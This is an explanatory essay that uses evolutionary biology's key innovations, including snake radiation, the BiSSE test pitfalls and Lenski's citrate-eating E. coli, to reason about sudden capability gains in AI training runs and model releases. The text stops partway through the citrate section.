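# What evolutionary biology on key innovations implies about sudden capability gains in AI

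## How evolution and gradient training each search for new abilities

In evolutionary biology, a key innovation is a new trait that lets the organisms that inherit it live in a new way, as wings did for insects. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* contrasts the ichthyosaurs, marine reptiles that arose abruptly about 250 million years ago, with early birds, which emerged gradually. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also gain some abilities abruptly. When an ability appears suddenly in evolution or AI, did several changes have to come together, did changes with no visible effect accumulate first, or did ordinary improvements cross a threshold?

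Frank, Wilkins and Gardner (2016) point out in *Puzzles in modern biology. II. Language, cancer and the recursive processes* that biologists struggle to decide between rival explanations for the great innovations because they happened so long ago. The fossil record can also make a slow history look fast. Molecular clocks, which date ancestors from differences in their descendants' DNA, put the origin of animals at about 780 million years ago, yet the oldest animal fossils are some 220 million years younger. Neural networks are easier to study because a researcher can save a network from before a sudden gain in ability, inspect it and train it again.

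### Three rival accounts

Under the co-requirement account, an ability needs two or more changes, each useless without the others. There should therefore be no useful partial progress before the jump, and supplying the missing changes should achieve nothing until all of them are present, when the ability should appear at once. Because the changes must come together by chance, the ability should appear at widely different times across repeats of the same history, and in some repeats never. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* attributes innovations that happened only once to the number of factors they required. A single occurrence is weak evidence for this account, though, because the first group to exploit an opportunity may keep later ones out.

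The silent-change account starts from differences that have no effect when they arise. Many DNA sequences can produce the same working enzyme, so a population can move among them without loss. Biologists call a set of such equivalent variants, connected by small mutations, a genotype network. In *Robustness and innovation in synthetic genotype networks*, Santos-Moreno, Tasiudi and colleagues (2023) built three of these networks from artificial gene circuits in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Different places on a network have different neighbours, some of which have a new trait. *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation* contrasts this with an old worry that selection for an existing function might keep a population from changing and so prevent novelty. If the account is right, performance stays flat before the jump while the underlying makeup keeps changing, and a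 restart from a late state reaches the ability sooner than a restart from an early state that performs equally well.

On the threshold account, each improvement is useful in itself, and the gain looks sudden only because of how it is tested. Suppose a task takes ten steps. A learner that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task in about 3% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in about 35%. If this account is right, a finer measure should show steady improvement before the jump, and repeated runs should reach the threshold at similar times.

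Under all three accounts, a pass-or-fail score can stay flat and then rise, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart. The accounts can also combine, since a silent change may turn out to be one of several required parts. This possibility matters for the laboratory bacteria that evolved the ability to eat citrate.

### How evolution searches

An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup, and its phenotype is the traits that result, from body shape to behaviour. A mutation is a random change in the genotype, such as a swap of one letter of DNA, that arises whether or not it would be useful. Selection occurs when carriers of one variant leave more offspring than carriers of another, so that the variant spreads. Fitness measures this reproductive success. Genetic drift is a change in how common variants are, caused by chance alone, and is strongest in small populations. A lineage is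 a line of descent, and a clade is one ancestor and all its descendants.

Biologists often picture evolution as movement over a landscape in which each genotype is a place and its fitness is the height. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) recounts a dispute between the population geneticists Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright about how populations move over this landscape. Fisher held that selection moves a large population predictably up any stable slope, and that drift matters little. Wright replied that such a climb ends at the nearest peak or on the first flat stretch. He proposed that small isolated groups drift at random, sometimes through less fit genotypes, until a few reach the foot of a higher peak and selection takes them up it. Those groups then send out more migrants, which spread their genes. Many biologists doubt that natural populations often divide into groups so small and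 isolated. The dispute matters for co-requirements because a trait that needs two changes at once has no slope leading to it.

### How gradient training searches

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would respond to a slight change in that weight, and then applies the update

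θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice the program estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data, which adds noise.

The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Language models first go through pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule rates them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning resembles mutation and selection more closely than pretraining does, because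 it can reward an ability only if that ability appears in at least one attempt.

### One training run as an evolving lineage

The simplest comparison treats a training run as the evolution of a lineage. Buckman defends this comparison in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. In his view, pretraining slowly compresses human text into weights, much as evolution compressed ancestral experience into DNA, and an animal's learning corresponds to what happens when people use the finished model.

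| Evolution | Gradient training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | A genome guides the growth of a brain and is far too small to list its connections; the weights are the connections themselves |
| Fitness | Negative loss | Fitness shifts with the environment and with competitors; pretraining loss refers to a fixed body of data |
| Mutation | Update | A mutation alters a few sites without regard to benefit; an update moves every weight in a computed direction |
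| Genetic drift | Batch noise | Drift comes from chance in who survives and reproduces; batch noise comes from chance in which data the program samples |
| Population | Single run | A population holds many variants at once and can recombine them through sex; a run holds one set of weights |

Mutations differ from gradient updates, but random changes can add up to something like a gradient step. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a procedure that never computes a gradient. It adds a small random number to every weight, measures the change in loss, ΔU, and keeps the new weights with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)), where β sets how strictly it rejects harmful changes. They proved that, in the limit of very small mutations of typical size σ, the weights move on average exactly as under gradient descent with learning rate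 βσ²/2. Over a tiny distance the loss is nearly linear, so a random change usually raises or lowers it slightly, and rejecting more of the changes that raise it moves the weights downhill on average.

That average leaves out the random movement in each step, which is much larger than the useful movement in a large network. When the procedure keeps only changes that do not raise the loss, the formulas of Whitelam and colleagues give a useful movement of about 0.4σ per step and a random movement of about σ√(N/2) for a network with N weights. With a million weights, the random movement is about 1,800 times the useful movement. The proof also assumes that each mutation changes every weight very slightly, whereas a DNA mutation usually changes one site or a few and can have a large effect.

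Selection follows a slope, even though mutation is blind. Grimmer cites geneticist Russell Lande's equation, Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄, in which the change in a population's average traits equals the slope of log average fitness multiplied by G, the population's heritable variation. Grimmer objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from statistical physics, not population genetics, and he instead derives noisy gradient ascent from mutation, selection and drift in asexual populations. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning methods in one form, made up of a force towards better performance, a rescaling of that force, a bias and some noise. He presents this as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so the shared form does not by itself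 predict that evolution and gradient training will produce sudden abilities equally often.

Evolution and gradient descent share mathematics but differ in two ways. A population cannot respond to selection in a direction in which it has no heritable variation, whereas plain gradient descent can change any weight that affects the loss. A gradient averaged over enough data will also reflect benefits so small that genetic drift would swamp them in a small population. Evolution may have the advantage where the landscape is perfectly flat, because the gradient there is zero while a population keeps producing mutants, and a rare one may carry two required changes at once.

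### One training run as a lifetime

A different mapping treats a training run as one organism's lifetime and the developers' search over architectures (network layouts) and training recipes as evolution. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, describes this mapping as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a network learns from data. The outer loop changes the starting weights or the learning algorithm between runs. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* uses the same loops but links them through a genome much smaller than the wiring it specifies, which avoids equating genotype with weights.

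An outer loop such as evolution can favour learners that start out no better than others. In Grimmer's model, a young bird faces a series of predators, and each failure to recognise one carries a probability ε of death. Its chance of surviving childhood is (1 − ε) raised to the number of failures. If ε is 10%, a bird that fails ten times has a 35% chance of surviving, while one that learns faster and fails only five times has a 59% chance. Selection therefore acts on the whole course of learning. In the simulations in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), evolved networks had no advantage in baseline performance but learned about ten times faster, so the change made by the outer loop became visible only once the inner loop ran.

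Biologists and AI researchers disagree about how much of evolution's work this mapping captures. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), argued that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm that then operates within a lifetime. He named the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as holding that learning within a lifetime matters less. *A critique of pure learning* stresses how much animal behaviour is innate and treats evolution as a slow way of extracting regularities from the world. The amount of data in a modern training run makes it even harder to separate the role of evolution from that of learning within a lifetime. Grimmer estimates that an unbroken chain of speakers hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would take in 730 billion words. The language model GPT-3 trained on roughly 300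 billion tokens in one run, and later models trained on trillions.

The mapping is weakest where it equates developers with natural selection. Engineers have reasons for most of the changes they make, and they can copy good ideas from rivals. *AI-GAs* (2019) calls this the "manual AI approach" and proposes automating the outer search. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* observes that existing automated search adjusts a handful of settings inside an algorithm that humans designed. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* adds that the tempo differs. Each brain started from scratch and took billions of learning steps for every step evolution took, but developers do not train AI systems that way.

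### Three kinds of sudden gain

A sudden capability gain is a large rise in what a model can do over a small change in training steps, model size or release date. Gains of these three kinds are separate events and need separate explanations.

A gain within a training run occurs between nearby checkpoints of one model. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed Pythia, a public family of language models, on a task that requires repeating an earlier sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. The jump coincided with changes in attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens the model draws on. The task needed one head to find the previous token and another to copy. When the researchers transplanted the attention patterns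 of the 16 most influential heads into the checkpoint before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too.

The need for two heads fits the co-requirement account, but either head may already have been useful for other text. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which covers three model families, an internal precursor consistently rose before the ability to copy repeated sequences did, so the parts did not all arrive at once. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that an ability can emerge suddenly while its mechanism develops gradually. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that batch size and context length (how much text the model processes at once) largely determine when one such copying mechanism appears, with little variation across three seeds. That regularity is closer to what the threshold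 account predicts.

A gain across sizes appears when comparing models with different numbers of weights. In the same experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, some of the smaller Pythia models never learned the repetition task, while all ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million did. The small model is not the large one's ancestor under either mapping, because each starts from its own random weights.

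Some gains appear between one model release and the next. On the problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3% and its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 97.6%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *Over eight months of progress in two* dates the two models to 5 February and 7 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2%, so the jump was sudden for Anthropic's models but much smaller for the field as a whole. Anthropic also reported that its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had begun to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. It credited advances by human researchers but withheld most of the details. The mapping that treats a training run as a lifetime fits this kind of gain best, although people made the decisive changes deliberately.

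## What a key innovation is, and whether it causes diversification

The ornithologist Alden Miller introduced the term "key innovation" in 1949. According to the encyclopedia article *Key innovation*, he meant "key adjustments" in structure and physiology that were essential to the origin of a major new group. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson described a lineage entering an adaptive zone, a set of related niches that its ancestors could not use. In a passage quoted in *Ecological opportunity and the adaptive diversification of lineages*, he added that the zone must be empty, or "so sparsely or marginally occupied that it involves no great competition". The biologist Ernst Mayr thought a new structure mattered when it allowed a new function, which could open a new zone. None of the three required the new group to produce species unusually fast.

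Later biologists wanted a definition based on something they could measure. Evolutionary trees built from DNA give branching dates even for groups with few fossils, so many researchers redefined a key innovation as a trait that raises a clade's diversification rate, the rate at which new species form minus the rate at which they go extinct. *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, a study of wasps, bees and ants, defends this definition as a simple first step. Other researchers have returned to the ecological definition.

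The two definitions classify the flamingo's bill differently. A flamingo feeds with its head upside down and pumps water through a fringed bill that strains out algae and small animals. Few other birds can feed this way, so the bill is a key innovation under the ecological definition. It does not qualify under the diversification definition, because flamingos have only six living species, while their closest living relatives, the grebes, have about twenty. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, lists flamingos and anteaters among the groups whose striking new traits never led to many species. A trait can also raise the number of species that a lineage eventually reaches, by giving it more niches to fill, without making it split faster than its relatives.

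Biologists use several related terms. Martin, McGirr and colleagues (2020), in *How to Investigate the Origins of Novelty*, define a novelty as a new structure, or an old one modified for a new function or ecological role. An adaptation, in the glossary of *Diversification in evolutionary arenas*, is a trait that evolved in response to selection by the conditions in question, and most adaptations are modest, such as thicker fur in a colder climate. Adaptive radiation is an outcome rather than a trait, which Stroud and Losos (2016), in *Ecological Opportunity and Adaptive Radiation*, define as the evolution of one ancestor into many ecologically different species. A lineage can also split rapidly into many species that all live in much the same way, for example when mountains separate its populations. Givnish (2015), in *Adaptive radiation versus ‘radiation’ and ‘explosive diversification’*,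 argues that biologists should distinguish this from adaptive radiation.

### The causal claim, step by step

The claim that a key innovation caused a group to diversify has four parts, each of which can be disputed: the trait arose in the group's ancestor, it opened a niche, the niche was unoccupied, and the group diversified because of the trait.

Saying that a key innovation arose can make a long process look like one event. *Key innovation* gives bird flight, which Mayr named as a key innovation in 1963, as an example of this error. Feathers, hollow bones and the wishbone appeared in dinosaurs that could not fly, and the deep breastbone that anchors the flight muscles of modern birds came after the earliest birds. Millions of years separate these changes. Jablonski thinks many key innovations formed this way, as a chain of traits in which the most striking one was necessary but not sufficient.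 The order is often hard to reconstruct from living species, because the animals that had only some of the traits are extinct.

Whether the trait opened a niche is also uncertain, because improving one kind of performance often worsens another. Wainwright and Price describe the strengthened throat jaws of wrasses, cichlids and damselfishes in *The Impact of Organismal Innovation on Functional and Ecological Diversification*. Fused lower jawbones and a muscular sling let these fish crush shells and tough plants. The same changes narrow the throat, so the fish cannot easily swallow large prey, and lineages with these jaws have evolved a diet of other fish less often than their relatives.

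A lineage sometimes enters a niche before it evolves the trait that seems to have given it access. Adhesive toepads, for example, let geckos and some other lizards cling to smooth leaves and trunks. In *Novel Tests of the Key Innovation Hypothesis*, Aryeh Miller and James Stroud (2022) reconstructed the history of habitat use across 2,692 lizard species. They found that lizards took to the trees more than 100 times, mostly without toepads, and that the pads tended to evolve in lineages that already lived there. The pads still seem to matter, because lineages without them left the trees at a higher rate, and ground-dwelling lineages that had them moved into the trees at a high rate. The test tracks changes in habitat, so it doesn't require counting species.

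The claim that the niche was free can be circular if the only evidence for it is the newcomer's success. Pupfish, small fish of the Caribbean and nearby coasts, allow an independent check. On San Salvador Island in the Bahamas, a generalist pupfish gave rise within 15,000 years to one species that bites scales off other fish and another that eats snails. Their jaws evolved more than 1,400 times as fast as those of generalists on neighbouring islands. Martin and colleagues found no such specialists on seven of those neighbouring islands, even though the pupfish there live in salty lakes of similar size and depth and also have few competitors. Across the pupfish's whole range, only one other lake, in Mexico, produced a comparable radiation. An open niche therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for such a radiation in these fish.

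The remaining claim is that the group diversified because of the trait. Wainwright and Price examined five feeding innovations in wrasses and their relatives. One is the split lower lip of cleaner wrasses, which exposes the teeth and helps them pick parasites off other fish. All five changed what the fish ate, but most did not lead to a wider variety of jaws or much ecological diversity. Some of the groups have so few species that the analysis could have missed an effect. Still, there is a general reason not to expect one, since selection favours a trait because it helps its present owners, whether or not it may lead to more species later.

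### Why the test needs repeated origins

A group with the trait also differs from other groups in many other ways, so biologists try to isolate the trait's effect by looking at many groups that acquired it independently. The oldest formal method compares sister clades, the two branches that descend from a single split. As *Ants Sow the Seeds of Global Diversification in Flowering Plants* explains, sister clades are the same age by definition, so the one with more species has diversified faster. In 1988 Charles Mitter and colleagues compared plant-eating insects with sister clades that ate other things, and the plant-eaters had more species in 11 of 13 pairs. If diet made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and 11 or more heads in 13 tosses come up about 1% of the time.

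The same arithmetic means that a trait that arose only once cannot be tested. A single comparison favours the trait half the time by chance. Five comparisons all point the same way, for or against the trait, 6.25% of the time by chance (2 × (1/2)⁵). For six, the figure is about 3%, which is below the customary 5% limit. Rabosky and Goldberg (2015), in *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation*, therefore set the minimum at six independent changes. Adding species does not help. The roughly 4,000 species of snake inherited their body plan from one ancestor, so they count as one observation, and everything else that ancestor passed on fits the data equally well.

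Sister-clade tests can still mislead. If lineages gain a trait more easily than they lose it, the trait can become common without speeding up diversification. *Key innovations and the ecology of macroevolution* also warns that comparisons of living species can miss what fossils would reveal.

### Tests that find effects of meaningless traits

Newer methods use the whole evolutionary tree. The best known is BiSSE, short for binary-state speciation and extinction. It assigns one speciation rate, λ₁, to lineages that have a trait and another, λ₀, to lineages that lack it. It also estimates how often lineages go extinct and how often they gain or lose the trait. A researcher fits the model once with λ₀ = λ₁ and once with the two rates free to differ, and checks whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain.

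Rabosky and Goldberg applied BiSSE to body size in whales. A model with separate speciation rates for small and large whales fitted better than a model with one rate (p = 0.02), so small whales seemed to form new species faster. They then simulated 400 traits that had no influence on speciation on the same tree. More than 77% of these traits showed a significant effect, compared with the roughly 5% expected from a sound test. On simulated trees in which every lineage split at the same rate, the figure was exactly 5%.

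Rabosky and Goldberg found the same problem in animals other than whales. When they repeated the simulations on 186 trees of birds, fishes, amphibians and reptiles, about 62% of the meaningless traits appeared to affect speciation. They also tested whether the number of letters in a species' Latin name was associated with its speciation rate. The association was significant in more than 69% of the trees in every group, and in 60 of the 61 fish trees.

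One cause is that a single event can produce the whole correlation. Dolphins have formed species faster than other whales, so any trait that is common in dolphins and rare elsewhere will seem to speed up speciation. BiSSE's statistical power comes from the total length of the branches where the trait and fast speciation coincide, not from the number of times they arose together independently. But this cannot be the full explanation, because all 1,000 trials still gave a significant result when Rabosky and Goldberg shuffled a trait at random among the living whales, which removes any consistent link with dolphins. They could not fully account for these results.

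Many published links between traits and diversification may therefore be false, but this flaw in the method does not show that traits have no influence. *Continuous traits and speciation rates* describes a simpler test for traits such as body size. The test compares the observed correlation between the trait and speciation rate with simulated correlations. It detected real effects about as well as the corresponding BiSSE-type model and rarely reported false ones.

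### How often radiations begin with a burst

Simpson's picture also implies that when a lineage enters an empty zone, its descendants should diverge quickly in size and shape at first, then more slowly as the niches fill. Harmon, Losos and colleagues (2010), in *Early Bursts of Body Size and Shape Evolution Are Rare*, looked for this pattern in 49 animal clades, including the famous adaptive radiations of Galápagos finches, *Anolis* lizards and African cichlids. They compared three models of how a trait evolves. In the first, the trait wanders at random at a constant rate. In the second, it wanders but tends to return to an optimum. In the third, the early-burst model, the rate of change at time t is σ₀²eʳᵗ, where σ₀² is the starting rate and r is negative, so change slows exponentially.

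| Best-fitting model | Body size (38 clades) | Body shape (29 clades) |
|---|---|---|
| Random wandering | 25 | 14 |
| Return to an optimum | 12 | 14 |
| Early burst | 1 | 1 |

Support for the early burst was weak even in the two clades where it fitted best, monitor lizards for size and legless geckos for shape. The test was less able to detect an early burst than a return to an optimum, but Harmon and colleagues argue that a sample this large should have revealed more bursts if they were common. *Topographically distinct adaptive landscapes for teeth skeletons and size* objects that body size is often a poor guide to how an animal lives, so studies of size could miss a burst in diet or teeth.

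Evidence for an early burst also depends on which group is analysed. When Harmon and colleagues joined their bird clades into one tree of 236 species, the early-burst model fitted far better than the others. *Mixed evidence for early bursts of morphological evolution* later searched for bursts inside larger trees of mammals, birds and reptiles, and also found no uniform pattern. The number of species, by contrast, often rises quickly at first and then levels off, so a burst of new species need not bring a burst of new forms.

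### Snakes and the limits of a single case

Snakes are a strong candidate for a radiation set off by a key innovation. *The macroevolutionary singularity of snakes* (Title, Singhal and colleagues, 2024) combined an evolutionary tree of 6,885 species of snakes and lizards with more than 60,000 records of what individual animals ate. By its estimates, snakes form new species about twice as fast as lizards, and their diets have evolved about three times as fast. Much of the difference in form and diet between snakes and lizards traces back to a single shift early in snake history.

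Title and colleagues then tested whether the traits usually credited for this success predict speciation rates across the whole tree. No single trait explained more than 1% of the variation. More than 25 groups of lizards have lost their limbs, but none has matched the snakes' success. The venomous Gila monster and its relatives have hardly diversified. Some legless geckos have highly flexible skulls but only a few species. Even within snakes, the splitjaws evolved a jaw unlike that of any other vertebrate, but the group consists of only two island species, which are endangered or recently extinct.

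These cases are strong evidence that limb loss, venom or a flexible skull is not enough by itself to set off a radiation, but they do not rule out a combination. According to the University of Michigan's *Snakes do it faster, better* (2024), snakes evolved long legless bodies, sharp chemical senses and flexible skulls at nearly the same time on an evolutionary timescale. If the radiation needed all three, it would be an example of co-requirement. But only one lineage with the full set radiated in this way, so comparing lineages cannot separate the effect of the combination from that of some other change in the same ancestor. Title and colleagues call the trigger "unknown and perhaps unknowable".

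A large number of species doesn't prove rapid diversification either, since some groups are large because they are old. Among the 42 snake and lizard groups with at least 50 species, Title and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of species and the speciation rate.

### Delays between origin and success

The traits that distinguish snakes began to evolve more than 100 million years ago, but snakes diversified mostly in the past 66 million years, after an asteroid impact wiped out about three quarters of plant and animal species. Jablonski calls such a delay a macroevolutionary lag and describes three ways it can arise.

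Some lags are artefacts. A clade that doubles its number of species every five million years has 16 species after 20 million years and about 1,000 after 50 million. Its success looks late and sudden even though its growth rate never changed, much as in the threshold account. Gaps in the fossil record can also create a false delay. Other lags end when a further trait evolves. The successful group should then have species-poor relatives that share many of its features but lack the last one, and Jablonski thinks that mammals and several major plant groups fit this pattern. The remaining lags end when the surroundings change, because a competitor dies out, the climate shifts or the lineage reaches new territory. Wagner (2017) separates the origin of a trait from its success because mutation can produce a trait long before any environment favours it.

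Jablonski suspects that most large radiations needed both the right traits and the right circumstances, which sometimes came millions of years apart. This is plausible, but it makes claims about key innovations harder to refute. The Hymenoptera study points out that a test may find no link between a trait and diversification because diversification increased only long after the trait evolved. But if any later increase counts as evidence for the trait's role, almost no evolutionary history could refute the claim. *Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification* proposes a stricter standard for the throat jaws of wrasses. If most wrasse species belong to young, fast-splitting subgroups that arose long after the jaws did, the jaws are a weak explanation for the family's diversity, even if they helped it to get started.

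### What a forecaster can use

Snakes diversified into thousands of species after losing their limbs, but fewer than one in 25 of the reptile lineages that lost their limbs succeeded on that scale. Snakes alone are therefore a misleading guide to what follows limb loss. Biologists tend to call a trait a "key innovation" when the group that has it flourished, so a list of key innovations leaves out most of the failures that a forecaster needs to estimate the odds. A forecaster can correct for this by choosing a class of new abilities by what they do, before looking at their outcomes, and then counting every case.

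The effect of an ability also depends on the opportunities available for using it. An AI forecast should therefore treat the appearance of a new ability and its later consequences as separate questions. A sudden rise in a test score may change little if existing tools already do the job or if something else the job requires is missing. An ability that models have had for some time may become important once that missing requirement is met.

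## The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Biologists reconstruct most key innovations from fossils and living species, but they observed one soon after it arose. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, identical except for harmless genetic markers, and let them evolve in separate flasks. About 15 years and 31,500 generations later, cells in one population began to feed on citrate. All the flasks had contained citrate from the start, but *E. coli* normally cannot eat it when oxygen is present. Darwin's Spectre's *The Forever Experiment* reports that none of the other eleven populations has evolved this ability after more than 80,000 generations.

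Each day the researchers move 1% of every culture into fresh liquid. The cells multiply a hundredfold, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 generations, and use up their food, the sugar glucose. The next transfer comes 16 to 18 hours later. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The cells survive freezing, so evolution can restart from any of these samples, much as training can restart from a checkpoint.

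The liquid contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces this surplus to a 1950 recipe for killing bacteria with penicillin, which extra citrate made deadlier. Later laboratories kept the recipe, although a tiny fraction of the citrate would have been enough for its other purpose, helping cells take up iron.

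### An old gene under a new switch

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced 29 clones (groups of cells each grown from a single cell) from the citrate-eating population. They divided the innovation into three stages. In potentiation, earlier mutations bring the new ability within reach. In actualization, the ability first appears. In refinement, further mutations make it effective.

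Actualization required no new protein, because *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a transporter that carries citrate into the cell. The cell normally uses this gene only when there is no oxygen. A copying error duplicated a segment of 2,933 DNA letters, and the second copy of *citT* landed behind another gene's promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches on the gene next to it. This promoter works when oxygen is present. The change is an example of co-option, in which something that selection favoured for one function is used for another.

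At first the new ability was almost useless. Blount and colleagues inserted the new arrangement into a late clone that could not eat citrate. Its descendants took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, much longer than the experiment's 24 hours between transfers. Even so, they had a 1.0% advantage when competing against the original clone.

Part of the problem was that the transporter brings in a molecule of citrate, which has six carbon atoms, only by sending out a smaller molecule such as succinate, which has four. Two kinds of mutation helped. Some cells gained more copies of the duplicated segment, up to nine. Another mutation switched on *dctA*, the gene for a transporter that brings succinate back in. Blount and colleagues thought the extra copies could explain the bacteria's later success, while Leon and colleagues attribute it mainly to *dctA*. *Fine-tuning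 citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, 2015) reports that the *citT* duplication and the *dctA* mutation are together enough for full citrate use, without any other mutation from the population's history.

The citrate users' share of the population rose and fell at first. The science writer Carl Zimmer recounts that they made up 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500 and 19% a thousand generations later, then nearly vanished at generation 33,000. Genetic sequencing suggests a lower share, with their branch at 5% or less until generation 32,500. Soon after generation 33,000, cells that used citrate well took over, and the population grew several-fold.

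Citrate use was a key innovation in the ecological sense, and it also created niches for other cells. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) found in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* that the citrate users released succinate and two similar compounds. A branch that still could not eat citrate evolved to feed on this waste. A community that had depended on one limiting food now had at least five. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* that the two kinds of bacteria lived together for more than 10,000 generations before the branch that could not eat citrate died out. *E. coli* is still poorly suited to a diet of citrate, and *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes substantial cell death among citrate users.

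### Restarting evolution from frozen samples

There were two obvious explanations for the long wait. Citrate use might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. Both explanations fit the success of only one population in twelve, since a rare random event would also tend to happen in only one.

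A replay experiment can distinguish between the two explanations. If the cause was a single rare mutation, cells from every point in the population's history should produce citrate users at the same low rate. If earlier mutations mattered, later cells should produce them at a higher rate. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the ancestor or among 9 × 10¹² cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations.

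When an event fails to occur in N trials, its probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. This gives an upper bound on the ancestor's rate of mutation to detectable citrate use of 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell-generation. Later clones mutated to citrate use more often, though still very rarely. Across all the replays, 13 of the 270 starting clones produced citrate users, 17 in total. All 13 clones came from generation 20,000 or later.

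The successes also clustered in one branch of the family tree. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three coexisting branches. In the branch that gave rise to citrate use in the original experiment, 8 of the 37 clones tested (22%) produced citrate users again, compared with 2 of 55 (4%) and 2 of 97 (2%) in the other two. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. Blount and colleagues inferred at least two potentiating mutations, one before the three branches separated and another in the branch that later evolved citrate use.

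Most evolution experiments give more repeatable results than the citrate case. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that replicate populations usually change in broadly similar ways, especially in overall fitness. All twelve of Lenski's populations evolved faster growth and larger cells. In another test, researchers took a clone from each population after 2,000 generations and replaced the glucose with maltose, another sugar. The clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at first, but within 1,000 generations their descendants' fitness had become much more similar.

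History can matter even when populations evolve in the same general direction. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually displaced a rival that had been fitter early on, so early fitness alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the winner. In replays from frozen clones, the eventual winner usually prevailed because it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. This advantage came from an interaction between mutations in two genes.

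### How earlier mutations helped

The earlier, potentiating mutations might have made the DNA around *citT* more likely to rearrange, or they might have changed what the rearrangement did. The second would be a case of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

Blount and colleagues tested for epistasis by adding many copies of the *citT* arrangement to the ancestor and to a clone from each of the three branches. All four could then grow on citrate, but the clone from the successful branch grew quickly and consistently, while the others started late and grew poorly. The effect of the added DNA therefore depended on the cell's other genes.

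The mutants from the replays are evidence against the other explanation. If earlier changes had primed one particular rearrangement, it should have recurred, but the cells switched on *citT* in many ways. Among the 19 mutants that Blount and colleagues examined, eight had duplications like the original, but no two had the same boundaries. In six others, a mobile piece of DNA had inserted near *citT* and switched it on. The rest had other changes, including one large inversion. These results do not rule out a general rise in the rate of rearrangement.

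One potentiating mutation probably affected citrate synthase, a central metabolic enzyme. *E. coli* releases acetate while it grows on glucose and eats it after the glucose runs out. Quandt and colleagues found that the mutation helped cells grow on acetate. It gave one strain an advantage of about 3.5% under the experiment's normal conditions. In another strain it had no detectable effect until the researchers added acetate. When they removed the mutation from the earliest known citrate user, the *citT* duplication became strongly harmful.

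Selection therefore seems to have favoured this mutation for a reason unrelated to citrate. Once cells could use citrate well, however, the altered enzyme slowed their growth, and several lineages evolved second mutations in the same gene that reduced the enzyme's activity below the ancestor's level. A change that helps an innovation appear may therefore hinder it later.

### Why a useful first step kept failing

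The early replays seemed to show that the ancestor needed several preparatory mutations before it could begin using citrate. Leon and colleagues revised this account in 2018 by measuring whether the first step was useful at each point in the population's history. They inserted a single copy of the *citT* arrangement into the ancestor and later strains, then grew each altered strain in the same flask as a matching strain without it and compared their growth.

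The first step raised fitness by about 1.0% in the ancestor and by 2.2% in the strain where it eventually succeeded. The ancestor's gain is close to the smallest difference the method can detect, and the evidence for any benefit there is weak (p = 0.033 in a one-sided test). Even so, the result makes it doubtful that the first step was useful only after other mutations had occurred.

The first step was harmful in 11 of 23 intermediate strains from the population's history, and it cut the fitness of five of those 11 by more than 20%. Several of the worst affected strains were on side branches and had mutations of their own, so Leon and colleagues grouped the strains that best represent the lineage leading to citrate use.

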